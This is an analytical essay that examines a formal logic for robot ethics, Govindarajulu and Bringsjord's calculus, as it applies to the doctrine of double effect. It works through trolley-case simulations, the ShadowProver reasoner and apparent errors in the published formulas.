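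The calculus makes obligation conditional because of a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. In the version given by Bringsjord and colleagues, a surgeon, Jones, ought to perform a lifesaving operation. If he performs it, he ought to tell the patient that he will. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. In fact, he does not perform it.

This situation is possible, but standard deontic logic derives a contradiction from it. Its operator, "it ought to be that", does not specify agents or conditions. From "he ought to operate" and "it ought to be that, if he operates, he tells the patient", it follows that he ought to tell the patient. But since he does not operate, it also follows that he ought not to tell the patient, and the axioms do not allow both.

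In the calculus, the two obligations about telling the patient keep their separate conditions, and no listed rule removes them, so this derivation cannot begin. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that their operator blocks all the standard contradictions of this kind, though they do not work through them. On this approach, an action is forbidden when the agent ought not to perform it.

The published grammar requires χ to be the performance or non-performance of an action, but in the trolley example χ is the statement that neither of two people ever dies. The meaning is clear enough, though a program that enforced the grammar would reject the example.

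### Rules for knowing, believing and intending

The symbol Γ stands for a set of statements, and Γ ⊢ φ means that φ is provable from Γ. The rules that matter most for double effect are:

```
R_K    K(a, t1, Γ)  and  Γ ⊢ φ  and  t1 ≤ t2       gives   K(a, t2, φ)
R_B    B(a, t1, Γ)  and  Γ ⊢ φ  and  t1 ≤ t2       gives   B(a, t2, φ)
R4     K(a, t, φ)                                  gives   φ
R14    B(a, t, φ)  and  B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ))
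       and  O(a, t, φ, χ)                          gives   K(a, t, I(a, t, χ))
```

The rules R_K and R_B close knowledge and belief under proof, so agents know everything provable from what they know and believe everything provable from what they believe. Anything an agent knows or believes at one time carries over to every later time. R4 makes whatever an agent knows true, but there is no corresponding rule for belief. Other rules ensure that agents know whatever they perceive and believe whatever they know.

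R14 is used to infer an agent's intentions from his obligations. In the trolley example, φ is the statement that the agent is in the trolley situation, and χ is the statement that neither of the two people on the main track dies. If he believes φ, believes that φ obliges him to bring about χ, and does have that obligation, then he knows that he intends χ, and so, by R4, he intends it. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017), a companion to the double effect paper, gives the full conclusion, with knowledge as well as intention.

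This rule is odd as psychology, partly because it requires the obligation to be real. People often act on obligations they only think they have, but if a bystander wrongly believes that he ought to push the man, we cannot use R14 to infer that he intends to. Someone would have to add the intention to the description by hand.

Second, the rule makes agents too good. Under R13, another of the listed rules, an agent who intends an action will perceive himself doing it. He knows whatever he perceives, and whatever he knows is true, so he does it. Combined with R14, this means that an agent performs every action that he ought to perform and believes he ought to perform, as long as he believes the obligation's condition holds. The 2014 rules already include versions of both, which leaves little room for the weak-willed agent that the calculus was supposed to model. Such an agent would have to be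 mistaken about his obligation or not believe that its condition holds.

The companion paper widens R13 to cover anything an agent intends, including states of the world. Taken literally, the widened rule implies that the two people on the track survive merely because the bystander knows he ought to save them, which is a contradiction if the trolley kills them in the rest of the description. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note in the companion paper that R13 ignores agents who fail to carry out their intentions. The paper on double effect avoids this problem by applying the rule only to actions.

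### Foreseeing a death without intending it

Rules R_K and R_B close knowledge and belief under proof, but no listed rule does the same for intention. This omission allows the logic to separate intending a harm from foreseeing it.

To see why, suppose we added the following rule, which might look reasonable:

```
I(a, t, χ)  and  K(a, t, χ → δ)     gives     I(a, t, δ)
```

The bystander intends that the two people survive. He also knows that he is about to turn the trolley and that the man on the side track will die. In this logic, "if χ then δ" is true whenever δ is true, so from his knowledge that the man will die he can prove "if the two survive, the man dies". Under the new rule, he would then intend the man's death. He would also intend everything else he knows, including facts unrelated to the trolley, so no action with a known bad effect could satisfy the doctrine's condition on intention.

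Without such a rule, R14 is the only listed rule that produces intentions. The man's death is not part of what the bystander is obliged to bring about, so there is no proof that the bystander intends it. This is weaker than a proof that the bystander does *not* intend it, which the calculus usually cannot supply. The 2017 definition requires only that the intention to harm not be provable.

However, the omission also blocks some sensible inferences about intention. If the terror bomber intends to break the enemy's resolve and has chosen to do it by killing civilians, we want to conclude that he intends to kill them, but no listed rule lets us. The 2017 definition therefore needs a separate condition to exclude harm used as a means. An agent who kills out of hatred fails the condition on intention only if someone has written his hatred into the description as an intention.

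The listed rules also provide no way to split an intention into parts. If an agent intends that neither of two people die, we cannot derive that the agent intends that the first person not die. This matters because the 2017 definition requires proof that the agent intends at least one particular good effect, and in the trolley example R14 produces an intention about both people together. A rule for splitting "and" would be easy to add and would not make foreseen harms intended.

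### Meaning without possible worlds

A logic usually comes with a semantics, an account of when its statements are true. The RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi* defines a logical system as including a formal language, inference rules and a semantics. For knowledge and belief, the most common semantics uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. On this account, an agent knows that the side track is empty if it is empty in every world compatible with what he knows.

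Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use proof-theoretic semantics for the modal operators instead of possible worlds, but keep the standard semantics for the first-order part. In proof-theoretic semantics, the meaning of an operator consists in the rules for proving things with it. Understanding K, for example, means knowing what justifies writing K(a, t, φ) and what we may conclude from it. The companion paper gives some reasons for rejecting possible worlds, including proofs that certain conceptions of them are inconsistent.

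This approach makes the calculus easy to extend, since adding an operator only requires supplying rules for it. Those rules can involve running other proofs. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used this to define when one effect is a means to another, by comparing what is provable before and after removing statements from Γ. The approach also makes closure optional. On the usual possible-worlds account, agents know every logical consequence of what they know, but here one could avoid this by deleting R_K.

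The disadvantage is that we lose an independent check on the rules. With a separate semantics, we could ask whether each rule leads only from truths to truths. If the rules themselves fix the meaning, that question has much less content, and we have to judge the rules by whether they are consistent together and give sensible results. The trouble with the wider version of R13 suggests that both need checking whenever somebody changes a rule.

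### How ShadowProver searches for a proof

The program ShadowProver searches for proofs in the calculus. It delegates as much of the work as possible to an existing first-order prover while avoiding the mistake in the knife proof. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) call this method shadowing in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*.

They first assign each statement a level. Level 0 is for simple statements with no internal structure, such as "it is raining". Level 1 is for statements with predicates or with words like "all" and "some", and level 2 is for statements with modal operators. To shadow a statement to level 1, the program replaces every part of it above level 1 with a new symbol, always using the same symbol for the same part. The knife example then becomes:

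```
A1                          (was K(a, Killer(owner(knife))))
not A2                      (was not K(a, Killer(Moe)))
Moe = owner(knife)
```

Neither A1 nor A2 contains any names, so the first-order prover has nothing to replace, and the contradiction disappears.

Shadowing hides what is inside the operators, which some proofs depend on, so the program alternates between the first-order prover and the modal rules. Govindarajulu and colleagues give the algorithm for a small fragment of the calculus that covers belief, obligation and goals. In this fragment, an agent who believes φ, and believes that φ obliges him to do χ, has χ as a goal. Unlike R14, this rule does not require the obligation to be real.

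In an example of my own, a bystander believes that a trolley is loose, that people are in danger if it is loose, and that he ought to turn it if people are in danger. We want to prove that turning the trolley is one of his goals.

```
B(a, 1, loose)
B(a, 1, loose → danger)
B(a, 1, O(a, 1, danger, turn))

to prove:  G(a, 1, turn)
```

1. The program replaces the three beliefs with A1, A2 and A3, and the statement to be proved with A4. The first-order prover cannot derive A4 from the other three.
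2. The program returns to the original statements and looks for modal rules to apply. The rule about obligations needs a belief that people are in danger, which is not there yet. But the program also reasons inside the bystander's beliefs. It takes "loose" and "loose → danger" out of the belief operator, derives "danger" and adds B(a, 1, danger) to the set.
3. It shadows the larger set and tries the first-order prover again, which still fails. The rule about obligations now applies, so the program adds G(a, 1, turn).
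4. On the next attempt, G(a, 1, turn) becomes A4, the very symbol that the prover is looking for, and the proof is complete.

If at some point the program can add nothing new, it reports failure.

The first-order prover is SNARK, an older program with built-in rules for simple arithmetic. Other researchers can add rules to ShadowProver or call it from Python. The system in *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017) pairs ShadowProver with a planner whose goals can include statements about one person's beliefs about another's beliefs. ShadowProver also made it possible to simulate false-belief tasks with any number of layers of belief about belief, according to *Logicist Computational Cognitive Modeling of Infinitary False Belief Tasks*.

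The prover only partly meets the 2006 paper's standard of readable proofs. Govindarajulu and colleagues still list understandable explanations among the requirements for a reasoner in ethics, but the first-order rule in their fragment is resolution, which Bringsjord and colleagues had rejected as unreadable. An overseer could probably follow the steps that use R14 more easily than the steps in between.

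### Agents who believe too much

Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone can believe the axioms of arithmetic without believing every theorem provable from them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept this, and offer closure as an idealisation that fits organisations and other deliberate, strategic agents better than it fits individual people.

For double effect, the idealisation makes agents foresee too much. A bystander who panics and never works out that the trolley will hit somebody still counts as believing it will, if this follows from his other beliefs. That may be acceptable for a robot with time to compute, but it would be a harsh way to judge a person.

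A more serious problem is that beliefs last for ever. Suppose the bystander believes at time 1 that nobody is on the side track, and at time 5 discovers that a man was there all along. R_B carries the old belief forward, so he now believes a contradiction. Everything is provable from a contradiction, so by the same rule he believes everything, including that there is a fire. If he has a real obligation to leave the building when there is a fire, R14 implies that he intends to leave. The problem doesn't arise in the trolley cases, because nobody in them changes his mind.

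Under the rule for communication, an agent who is told that φ comes to believe only that the speaker believes φ. A robot that receives conflicting reports from two others therefore does not automatically believe a contradiction, but it still has to decide what to do. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) took up the problem of deciding an ethical question when reports conflict.

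### When the search finds nothing

No algorithm can determine, for every set of first-order statements, whether a given conclusion follows from it. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if there is one, but may never end if there isn't. The calculus contains first-order logic, so it has the same problem. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord were "cautiously optimistic" because people who verify software face the same difficulty and often overcome it.

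In practice, the search for a contradiction needs a time limit. When Govindarajulu and Bringsjord checked whether a set of statements was consistent, their program treated the set as consistent if it found no contradiction within the limit. A longer limit makes this assumption safer but not certain.

How much a time limit matters depends on what one is trying to prove. Under the 2006 proposal, a robot acts only after finding a proof that the action is permissible, so a search that stops too early makes it overcautious. The 2017 definition's condition on intended harm, however, holds if there is *no* proof that the agent intends the harm, so stopping too early could let a forbidden action through. This risk is small in the trolley cases, which have no more than 39 background statements each. It would be much larger for the hospital robots of the 2006 paper, which allowed for up to four million.

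A prover is sound if every result it returns follows from the rules, and complete if it can find every proof the rules allow. An incomplete prover might never find a proof that an agent intends a harm, even if the rules allow one. In 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues still listed proving soundness and completeness as future work, even for a core part of the calculus. They also could not directly compare ShadowProver with other modal provers, since nobody had built a similar system for this calculus. A brief search in October 2026 found no later proof of either property.

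In August 2026, Bringsjord's group, the RAIR Lab, listed several reasoners besides ShadowProver on its website, including Talos, MATR and SemanticProver. According to another of the lab's pages, Talos was also built for this calculus. The lab does not say on either page that any of these reasoners has replaced ShadowProver.

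## The 2017 definition, tested on two trolley cases

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used the calculus to formalise double effect as four conditions, F1 to F4, all of which an action must meet to comply with the doctrine. They tested a switch case and a push case, and reported that turning the trolley complies but pushing the man does not.

### The two simulated cases

Each case has two tracks and three people, P1, P2 and P3. The trolley threatens two people instead of the usual five, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that the number does not matter to the computation as long as it is more than one. The trolley starts at position 0 on track 1 at time 0 and moves forward one position at each moment if nothing interferes. P1 is at position 4 and P2 is at position 5, and neither can move in time.

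In the switch case, P3 is at position 3 on track 2. When the trolley reaches position 3 on track 1, the agent can divert it to position 0 on track 2. In the push case there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 onto position 3 of track 1. The collision kills him, damages the trolley and stops it.

These positions fix when the trolley hits each person:

| Person | Agent does nothing | Agent turns the trolley | Agent pushes P3 |
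|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Time 4 | Never | Never |
| P2 | Time 5 | Never | Never |
| P3 | Never | Time 6 | Time 3 |

A utility function, μ, gives every state of the world a number at each moment. Here it gives −1 for each person who is dead and 0 for everything else. An action's net utility must exceed a threshold, γ, which is 0.5 in both cases.

The background axioms, Γ, also include the agent's duty in the trolley situation, σ, to ensure that neither P1 nor P2 is ever dead. The agent knows he is in this situation and believes he has this duty, so by rule R14 he intends that neither of them die.

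### F1: the action is not forbidden

The first condition corresponds to the traditional requirement that the act be good in itself or at least indifferent. In prose, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require the action to rank as neutral or better in a hierarchy of actions that runs from forbidden to obligatory. An action is forbidden if the agent ought not to perform it, so we would expect the formal condition to be:

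```
Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, not happens(action(a, α), t))
```

The symbol ⊬ means "does not prove". In words, nothing in the background axioms proves that agent *a* ought to refrain from action α at time *t*. However, the formula in the July 2017 preprint has an extra negation:

```
Γ ⊬ not O(a, t, σ, not happens(action(a, α), t))
```

This requires that Γ not prove that the action is permitted, which is nearly the opposite of the condition's purpose. If Γ is consistent and proves that bombing civilians is forbidden, it cannot also prove that bombing them is not forbidden, so the bombing passes. An action that Γ proves to be permitted would fail.

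This is almost certainly a slip. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that the action "is not forbidden" both in the sentence introducing the formula and in the conference version. There are two simple corrections. Removing the extra "not" gives the formula we expected, under which an action passes unless someone can prove that it is forbidden. Changing ⊬ to ⊢ gives a stricter condition, under which an action passes only if someone can prove that it is not forbidden. This is closer to the group's 2006 proposal, in which a robot needed a proof of permissibility before it could act.

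The slip would not have shown up in the trolley cases. The only obligation described for them is the duty to save P1 and P2, so there is apparently no proof that turning the trolley or pushing P3 is forbidden, and no proof that either is permitted. Both actions therefore pass F1 as printed and with the extra "not" removed. Under the stricter correction, both would fail unless a programmer added explicit permissions. Since Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that both actions pass, removing the "not" is the better guess at what they meant.

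### F2: the good outweighs the harm

The second condition is a version of proportionality. It adds up utilities from the moment after the action to the horizon, H, which is the last moment that counts:

```
Γ ⊢  Σ  [  Σ μ(f, y)   −   Σ μ(f, y)  ]   >   γ
    y      f in α_I        f in α_T

y runs from t + 1 to H
α_I = the fluents that the action starts
α_T = the fluents that the action ends
```

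Suppose a fire has a utility of −1 at each moment. Putting it out subtracts that −1, which adds 1 for each moment up to the horizon. If the horizon is ten moments away, the action scores 10.

This works for harms that are already happening, but the deaths of P1 and P2 have not happened yet. Turning the trolley ends the state of its being on track 1 and starts the state of its being on track 2, and both have a utility of 0. If we also count later results of the action, it starts the state of P3's being dead, which has a utility of −1 at each moment. With these utilities, the printed formula gives a positive score only to an action that ends the state of somebody's being dead, and turning the trolley does not do this because P1 and P2 are alive when the agent acts. The formula therefore leaves out the two averted deaths, and both turning the trolley and pushing P3 score zero or less.

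Giving a positive utility to being alive would not help, because P1 is already alive and the action does not start that state. A programmer could add a "rescued" state with positive utility, but would then have to specify who counts as rescued, which the simulation is meant to determine.

A better correction is to compare what happens if the agent acts with what happens if he does nothing, which is probably what the program did. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated each case with and without the action, and say that the simulations helped them compute F2. They did not publish the scores or the horizon, so the figures below are reconstructed from their track positions and utilities, on the assumption that a person is dead from the moment the trolley hits him.

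At horizon 10, if the agent does nothing, P1 is dead from time 4 to time 10, which is seven moments, and P2 is dead from time 5 to time 10, which is six. The total is −13. If the agent turns the trolley, P3 is dead from time 6, for a total of −5. If the agent pushes P3, he is dead from time 3, for a total of −8.

| Horizon | Do nothing | Turn the trolley | Push P3 | Gain from turning | Gain from pushing |
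|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | −5 | −1 | −4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | −13 | −5 | −8 | 8 | 5 |

On this reading, turning the trolley passes F2 at every horizon from 4 onwards. Pushing fails at horizon 5, where it only ties with doing nothing, and passes from horizon 6. If death instead begins one moment after the collision, every result shifts one moment later, so the tie comes at horizon 6. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that the two cases differ only in F4, so they must have used a horizon late enough for pushing to pass F2.

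The push scores worse than the switch because P3 dies three moments sooner, and that timing depends on where people happen to be standing. With a threshold of 6 instead of 0.5, F2 would have accepted the switch and rejected the push at horizon 10. The program would then have given the familiar verdicts without checking whether anybody's death was a means.

Because all the utilities are whole numbers, any improvement, even one person being alive for one extra moment, meets the published threshold of 0.5. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which requires the benefits to outweigh the harm "by a significant amount".

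F2 also counts the moments people spend dead rather than the number of deaths. Suppose P1 were alone on the main track. If the agent does nothing, P1 dies at time 4; if he turns the trolley, P3 dies at time 6. Turning it kills one person to save another, yet it gains two moments and passes F2 only because the trolley takes longer to reach P3. Pereira and Saptawijaya's program would have let the trolley continue. Moschella's complaint that trolley cases turn proportionality into a sum applies to any version of F2, but even someone who accepts using a sum would probably not choose this one.

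### F3a: the agent intends some good

The condition on intention has two parts. The informal version of the first part requires the agent to intend *only* the good effects. The formal version requires him to intend at least one:

```
Γ ⊢  I(a, t, Holds(f, y))         for some good f in α_I
  or I(a, t, not Holds(f, y))     for some bad f in α_T

for some y after t and no later than H
```

The formal version is more sensible because people intend many things that are neither good nor bad. A bystander who turns the trolley, for example, intends his hand to move.

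No state in the trolley cases has a positive utility, so the agent can meet the second line only by intending that something bad not hold. The natural candidate is P1 being dead. But the action doesn't end this fluent, for the same reason that the printed F2 failed. We therefore have to read α_T as including bad states that would have held if the agent had done nothing.

The intention that R14 supplies is also too general for F3a. It covers both people at all times, whereas F3a needs an intention about one person at one time, such as P1's not being dead at time 5. No listed rule derives the specific intention from the general one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that ShadowProver verified F3a in both cases, so the program presumably had an extra rule or a simpler statement of what the agent intends.

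A remark in brackets adds a requirement missing from the formula, that F2 should still hold after we remove all the other good effects. This prevents agents from getting credit for good they did not aim at. Suppose a man turns the trolley to protect his bicycle on the main track and does not care about the two people. The action may have good results overall, but saving a bicycle would not justify killing P3.

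If we apply this requirement to one rescue at a time, either rescue is enough in the switch case, because P1 would have died two moments before P3 does, and P2 one moment before. In the push case, neither is enough, because P3 dies before either of them would have. The push would therefore fail F3a at every horizon, again because of where the people are standing. Since the published result is that both actions pass, the two rescues must count together, which is reasonable because the agent intends both.

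### F3b: nobody can prove that the agent intends harm

The second part of the condition on intention covers bad effects:

```
Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(f, y))          for every bad f in α_I
Γ ⊬ I(a, t, not Holds(f, y))      for every good f in α_T

for every y after t and no later than H
```

In words, it must not be provable that the agent intends any bad state he starts or the loss of any good state he ends. In both trolley cases, the bad state is that P3 is dead. We can derive only the intention to save P1 and P2, so both actions pass.

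But F3b does not require that the agent lacks the bad intention, only that nobody can prove he has it. An agent can pass in several ways that have nothing to do with good motives:

- The programmer leaves the intention out. The man who turns the trolley because he hates P3 passes if Γ does not mention his hatred.
- The intention is in Γ, but in a form that the rules cannot use. Suppose Γ states that the agent intends P3 to be dead at time 6 *and* P1 to be alive. No listed rule separates the two halves, so there is no proof that he intends P3 to be dead.
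- The agent intends something that has no negative utility. A man who pushes P3 could intend only that P3's body be at position 3 on the track. Only being dead has a negative utility, so F3b does not apply to that intention.
- The harm does not happen. Suppose a man turns the trolley to kill an enemy who, as he wrongly believes, is on the side track. The enemy's death is not an effect of the action, so F3b does not check whether he intended it.

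A time limit on the search for a proof would add another way to pass, as the previous section described.

We could make F3b stricter by requiring a proof that the agent does *not* intend the harm. The listed rules rarely allow such a proof, so almost every agent would then fail, including the ordinary bystander at the switch. We could avoid this by treating the list of intentions in Γ as complete, so that anything missing from it counts as not intended. That might be acceptable for a planning program whose goals are all in one file, but much less so for a person, or for any system whose designers have to guess its goals.

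F3a gives a little protection here. An agent we know nothing about passes F3b, because we cannot prove that he intends anything bad, but fails F3a, because we cannot prove that he intends anything good. But once Γ includes one sufficiently good intention, he passes both conditions, however many bad intentions go unrecorded.

F3b separates agents who act alike when a bad intention is recorded in a form that the rules can use. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving systems that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog and have the same utilities, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Only the other complies with double effect. The simulations did not include this example.

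### The verdict on pushing comes from F4

F4, the means test, requires that the harm not be a means to the good. It holds in the switch case and fails in the push case. The table gives the published size and run times for each case.

| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Statements in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
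| Check of F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result of F4 | Holds | Fails |

ShadowProver also took 0.57 seconds to check F1, F3a and F3b for both cases together, bringing the total to about 4.2 seconds. Rejecting the push under F4 was about nine times faster than accepting the switch, probably because one harm that serves as a means is enough to reject an action, whereas accepting an action requires checking every combination of harm and good.

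Govindarajulu and Bringsjord later called this a "stopwatch" test of the first four clauses. It is good evidence that the method is fast enough for very small problems, but little evidence about larger ones, because the two cases are almost the same size and there is no third measurement to show how the time grows with problem size.

F1, F2, F3a and F3b hold in both cases, so they cannot explain why only one action complies. In particular, the intention operator makes no difference to the verdict.

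The agent's intention could not have made a difference between the two cases, because Govindarajulu and Bringsjord derive it from his duty, which is the same at the switch and on the footbridge. This does not show that people who turn a trolley and people who push someone have the same intentions.

On the traditional view, pushing the man violates both the condition on intention and the condition on means, whereas under the 2017 definition it violates only the condition on means. The verdict is the same here, but if F4 wrongly classifies a harm as a side effect, F3b will not flag the error unless the programmer has recorded the intention separately.

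The choice of cases also limits what we can learn from the agreement with human judgment. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated versions of Hauser and colleagues' cases of Denise at the switch and Frank on the footbridge. A program that only forbade touching people would have given the same two verdicts. The cases of Ned and Oscar would have been a harder test because both men throw a switch.

### What the programmer supplies

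Much of the moral judgement in the simulations comes from three inputs: the duty to save P1 and P2, the utilities and the list of forbidden actions.

The duty is the oddest of the three. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred to derive it from more basic premises, but they defend stipulating it on the grounds that people in experiments "are asked explicitly to save the persons". But Hauser and colleagues asked their participants whether it was permissible for Denise to switch the train, and did not tell them that she had a duty to do so. Many people who think she is permitted to switch it would deny that she is obliged to.

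The duty also creates a problem in the push case. The agent ought to ensure that P1 and P2 survive, but he can do so only by pushing P3, which violates double effect. Doing nothing also fails the test if we count it as an action, because its score compared with itself is zero and F2 requires more than 0.5. The duty and the test do not formally contradict each other, since an action that fails the test is not thereby forbidden in the calculus. But a robot would need another rule to decide what to do.

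F2 depends almost entirely on the utilities, because once we know who dies and when, we only have to add them up. If a programmer gave P3 a higher value than the other two, for instance because he was a child, turning the trolley could fail F2. The logic gives us no way to judge whether that valuation would be right. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that learning a utility function may be very hard, and assume that one is available.

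The list of forbidden actions determines whether an action satisfies F1. If we add a rule against pushing people onto railway tracks, the push fails F1 and we no longer need F4 to reject it. If we add a rule against any action that kills someone, the switch fails as well, and double effect can no longer permit any action that kills. The doctrine is useful only if the list doesn't cover the action in question. The traditional first condition has a similar difficulty, since it requires judging the act apart from the effects covered by the other conditions. The calculus at least makes this separation visible, because it names the action types "switch" and "push" without referring to anybody's death.

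The logic itself derives who will die and when from the positions and the rules of motion. It also derives an intention from the duty, though in these cases this does little more than copy the duty into another operator. Finally, it determines whether the harm is a means, without the programmer labelling it as one. This last step decides the two cases, and it doesn't use knowledge, belief or intention.

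The other conditions still matter. A definition of double effect should reject an agent who kills out of hatred or who kills a thousand people to save two, and F4 alone would reject neither if the deaths were side effects. But the two simulations don't test F1 to F3b, because no action in either case fails any of them. Testing them would require cases where exactly one of these conditions fails, just as only F4 fails in the push case.

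### Stronger versions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest several ways to strengthen the definition. The simplest is to lengthen the horizon, *H*. They say "increasing *H* will give us stronger versions of the doctrine", which would mean that an action that complies at a long horizon also complies at every shorter one.

This is true of F3b and F4, which must hold at every moment up to the horizon, so a later horizon gives an action more chances to fail. It is not true of F2, where a later horizon can make a failing action pass. Suppose we move P3 in the switch case from position 3 to position 1 on the side track, so that the trolley hits him at time 4, the same time it would have hit P1. At horizon 4, one person has been dead for one moment whether or not the trolley is turned, so turning it gains nothing and fails. At horizon 5, doing nothing leads to a total of 3 moments of death and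 turning the trolley leads to 2, so turning it gains 1 and passes.

A longer horizon can also have the effect that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe. Suppose that, in addition to P3, three people are on the side track at position 20, and that the trolley keeps going after it hits him and reaches them at time 23. At horizon 10, turning the trolley still gains 8, because the three deaths are too late to count. The gain is still 2 at horizon 31 and falls to zero at horizon 32, so the action fails there. Until then, F2 allows killing four people to save two, because the four die later.

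They also propose an infinite horizon, which they think would work if formalised carefully, since a finite number of first-order axioms can describe an infinite model. The computation might be manageable, but the total is minus infinity whether the agent does nothing, leaving P1 and P2 dead for ever, or turns the trolley, leaving P3 dead for ever. We would have to compare the two courses moment by moment before adding anything up. From time 6 onwards, turning the trolley leaves one fewer person dead at every moment, so the gain eventually exceeds any threshold. The threshold would then have no effect in any case where the action permanently leaves fewer people dead. In reality, all three would eventually die of something else, and the gain would stop growing.

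Another proposal is to apply the test to an agent's whole conduct instead of one action:

```
for all α, t:   DDE(Γ, σ, a, α, t, H)
```

Here DDE(...) means that the action meets F1 to F4. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord intend the formula to mean that agent *a* complies at all times in situation σ. Taken literally, it covers every action type, including those the agent never performs. No agent could satisfy it in the push case, because pushing P3 is an action type that does not comply.

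Restricting the formula to actions that the agent actually performs would still leave it too strict. F2 requires every action to do some good, so an agent who scratches his nose would violate double effect. The doctrine is supposed to apply only to actions with a seriously harmful effect, so the formula would need a condition limiting it to those actions.

The most ambitious version covers all situations as well:

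```
for all σ, α, t:   DDE(Γ, σ, a, α, t, H)
```

A proof of this, with suitable restrictions, would be very valuable because it would cover situations nobody had thought to simulate. But σ stands for a statement, and the version of the calculus that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used cannot quantify over statements. As a further strengthening, they mention adding the fifth condition they had left out, on whether the agent would rather not have had to act.

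They also define compliance from outside the calculus. A person running the prover can establish that an action complies, but the agents in the simulation cannot know or believe that it does. This would matter for a team of robots. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would like to write that one agent knows that another knows that a third agent's action complies. They expect this to be difficult because compliance depends on what is provable, and a logic that can refer to its own proofs must be designed carefully to stay consistent.

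## How the definition decides that a harm is a means

Only F4 separates the push from the switch, so the definition depends on how well it identifies when a harm is a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test whether a harm is a means by describing the same case without the victim. The harm was a side effect if the good effect still comes about, and a means if it doesn't. This approach is attractive because the programmer can use the axioms that already describe the case, without adding others about which harms serve which ends.

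### Leaving out everyone the harm mentions

The test has three steps:

1. Collect every name that appears in the harm. If the harm is that P3 is dead, the only name is P3. In examples from the conference version of the paper, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord collect just `jack` from `hungry(jack)`, but `jack`, `sister(mary)` and `mary` from `married(jack, sister(mary))`.
2. Remove every background axiom that contains any of those names. General rules, such as "anybody a trolley hits dies", contain no names and therefore stay.
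3. Find out whether the remaining axioms prove that the good effect does not happen.

Step 2 assumes that everything has only one name. When something has several names, a longer version also removes any axiom containing another name that Γ proves refers to the same thing. Otherwise, facts about "the man on the bridge" would remain after we had removed P3.

In symbols, ⊙(f) is the set of names in the state *f*, and ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) is the set of axioms that remain after step 2. The operator ▷ means "is a means to". With one correction, its definition is:

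```
Γ ⊢ ▷( Holds(f, t1), Holds(g, t2) )      if and only if

    Γ ⊢ t2 > t1,  and

    if    Γ ⊢ Holds(f, t1)  and  Γ ⊢ Holds(g, t2)
    then  ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ not Holds(g, t2)
```

The harm must come before the good, and the remaining axioms must prove the good effect false. It is not enough that they no longer prove it true. Three parallel versions cover effects that consist in something's not being the case, such as P1's not being dead. F4 then requires that no bad effect be a means to any good effect, at any times after the action and up to the horizon:

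```
Γ ⊢ not ▷( Holds(bad, t1), Holds(good, t2) )
```

The version above corrects the printed definition, which has Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) instead of ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)). Since ⊗ already gives the axioms we want to keep, subtracting them from Γ leaves only the axioms that mention the victim, which we wanted to remove. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord introduce the formula by describing what changes "when we remove formulae that contain entities involved in f", so the minus sign is almost certainly a slip.

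### The switch and the push

In the push case, leaving out P3 removes his position and also the push, because the description of the push names the person pushed. The trolley, the tracks and the other two people remain, and with nothing to stop it, the trolley kills P1 at time 4 and P2 at time 5. They survive if P3 is there, so his death is a means to their survival and F4 fails.

In the switch case, leaving out P3 removes only his position on the side track. The agent still turns the trolley, because the description of that action mentions a trolley and two tracks but no person. The remaining axioms do not prove that P1 or P2 ever dies, so P3's death is a side effect and F4 holds.

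| Case | What happens to P1 and P2 without P3 | F4, corrected | F4, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | They survive | Holds | Holds |
| Push | The trolley kills them | Fails | Holds |

The last column shows that the minus sign matters. The axioms about P3 alone include no trolley and no rule about what trolleys do, so we cannot prove from them that anybody else dies. The push would then pass, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that it fails, so their program cannot have followed the printed formula. ShadowProver took 0.055 seconds to reject the push and 0.49 seconds to accept the switch.

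Both results also depend on how the programmer divides the facts into axioms. Suppose the push case has one axiom placing the trolley on the main track and another placing P3 on the bridge. Joining them into one axiom with "and" doesn't change what Γ proves. But leaving out P3 now removes the trolley too, so nothing kills P1 and P2, and the test permits the push.

The programmer could prevent this by splitting every axiom at "and", but names can cause a similar problem. Suppose the only name for the side track is `track_of(P3)`. Leaving out P3 then removes the statement that the agent turns the trolley onto that track. The trolley stays on the main track and kills P1, so the test forbids turning it.

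### Stones, bats and windows

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate the operator with a stone thrown at a window. If we remove the stone, the window doesn't break, so the throw is more than incidental to the breakage. They concede that the definition is "far from perfect" and becomes unintuitive when the same object appears in both events, as when a bat hits a window. If we remove the bat and the window, the window doesn't break, but a missing window couldn't break in any case.

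The stone example has the same defect. "Throwing a stone at a window" mentions the window, so the definition removes the window as well as the stone, although their explanation removes only the stone.

They maintain that the definition still works when the events share an object. It gives the right answer about the bat, but it would give the same answer if the bat had done nothing. Suppose someone swings a bat at the window and misses, and a moment later a falling branch breaks it. Leaving out every statement about the bat or the window also removes the statement that the branch hit the window. Nothing then breaks the window, so the definition counts the swing as a means to the breakage.

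### A drug that relieves pain and hastens death

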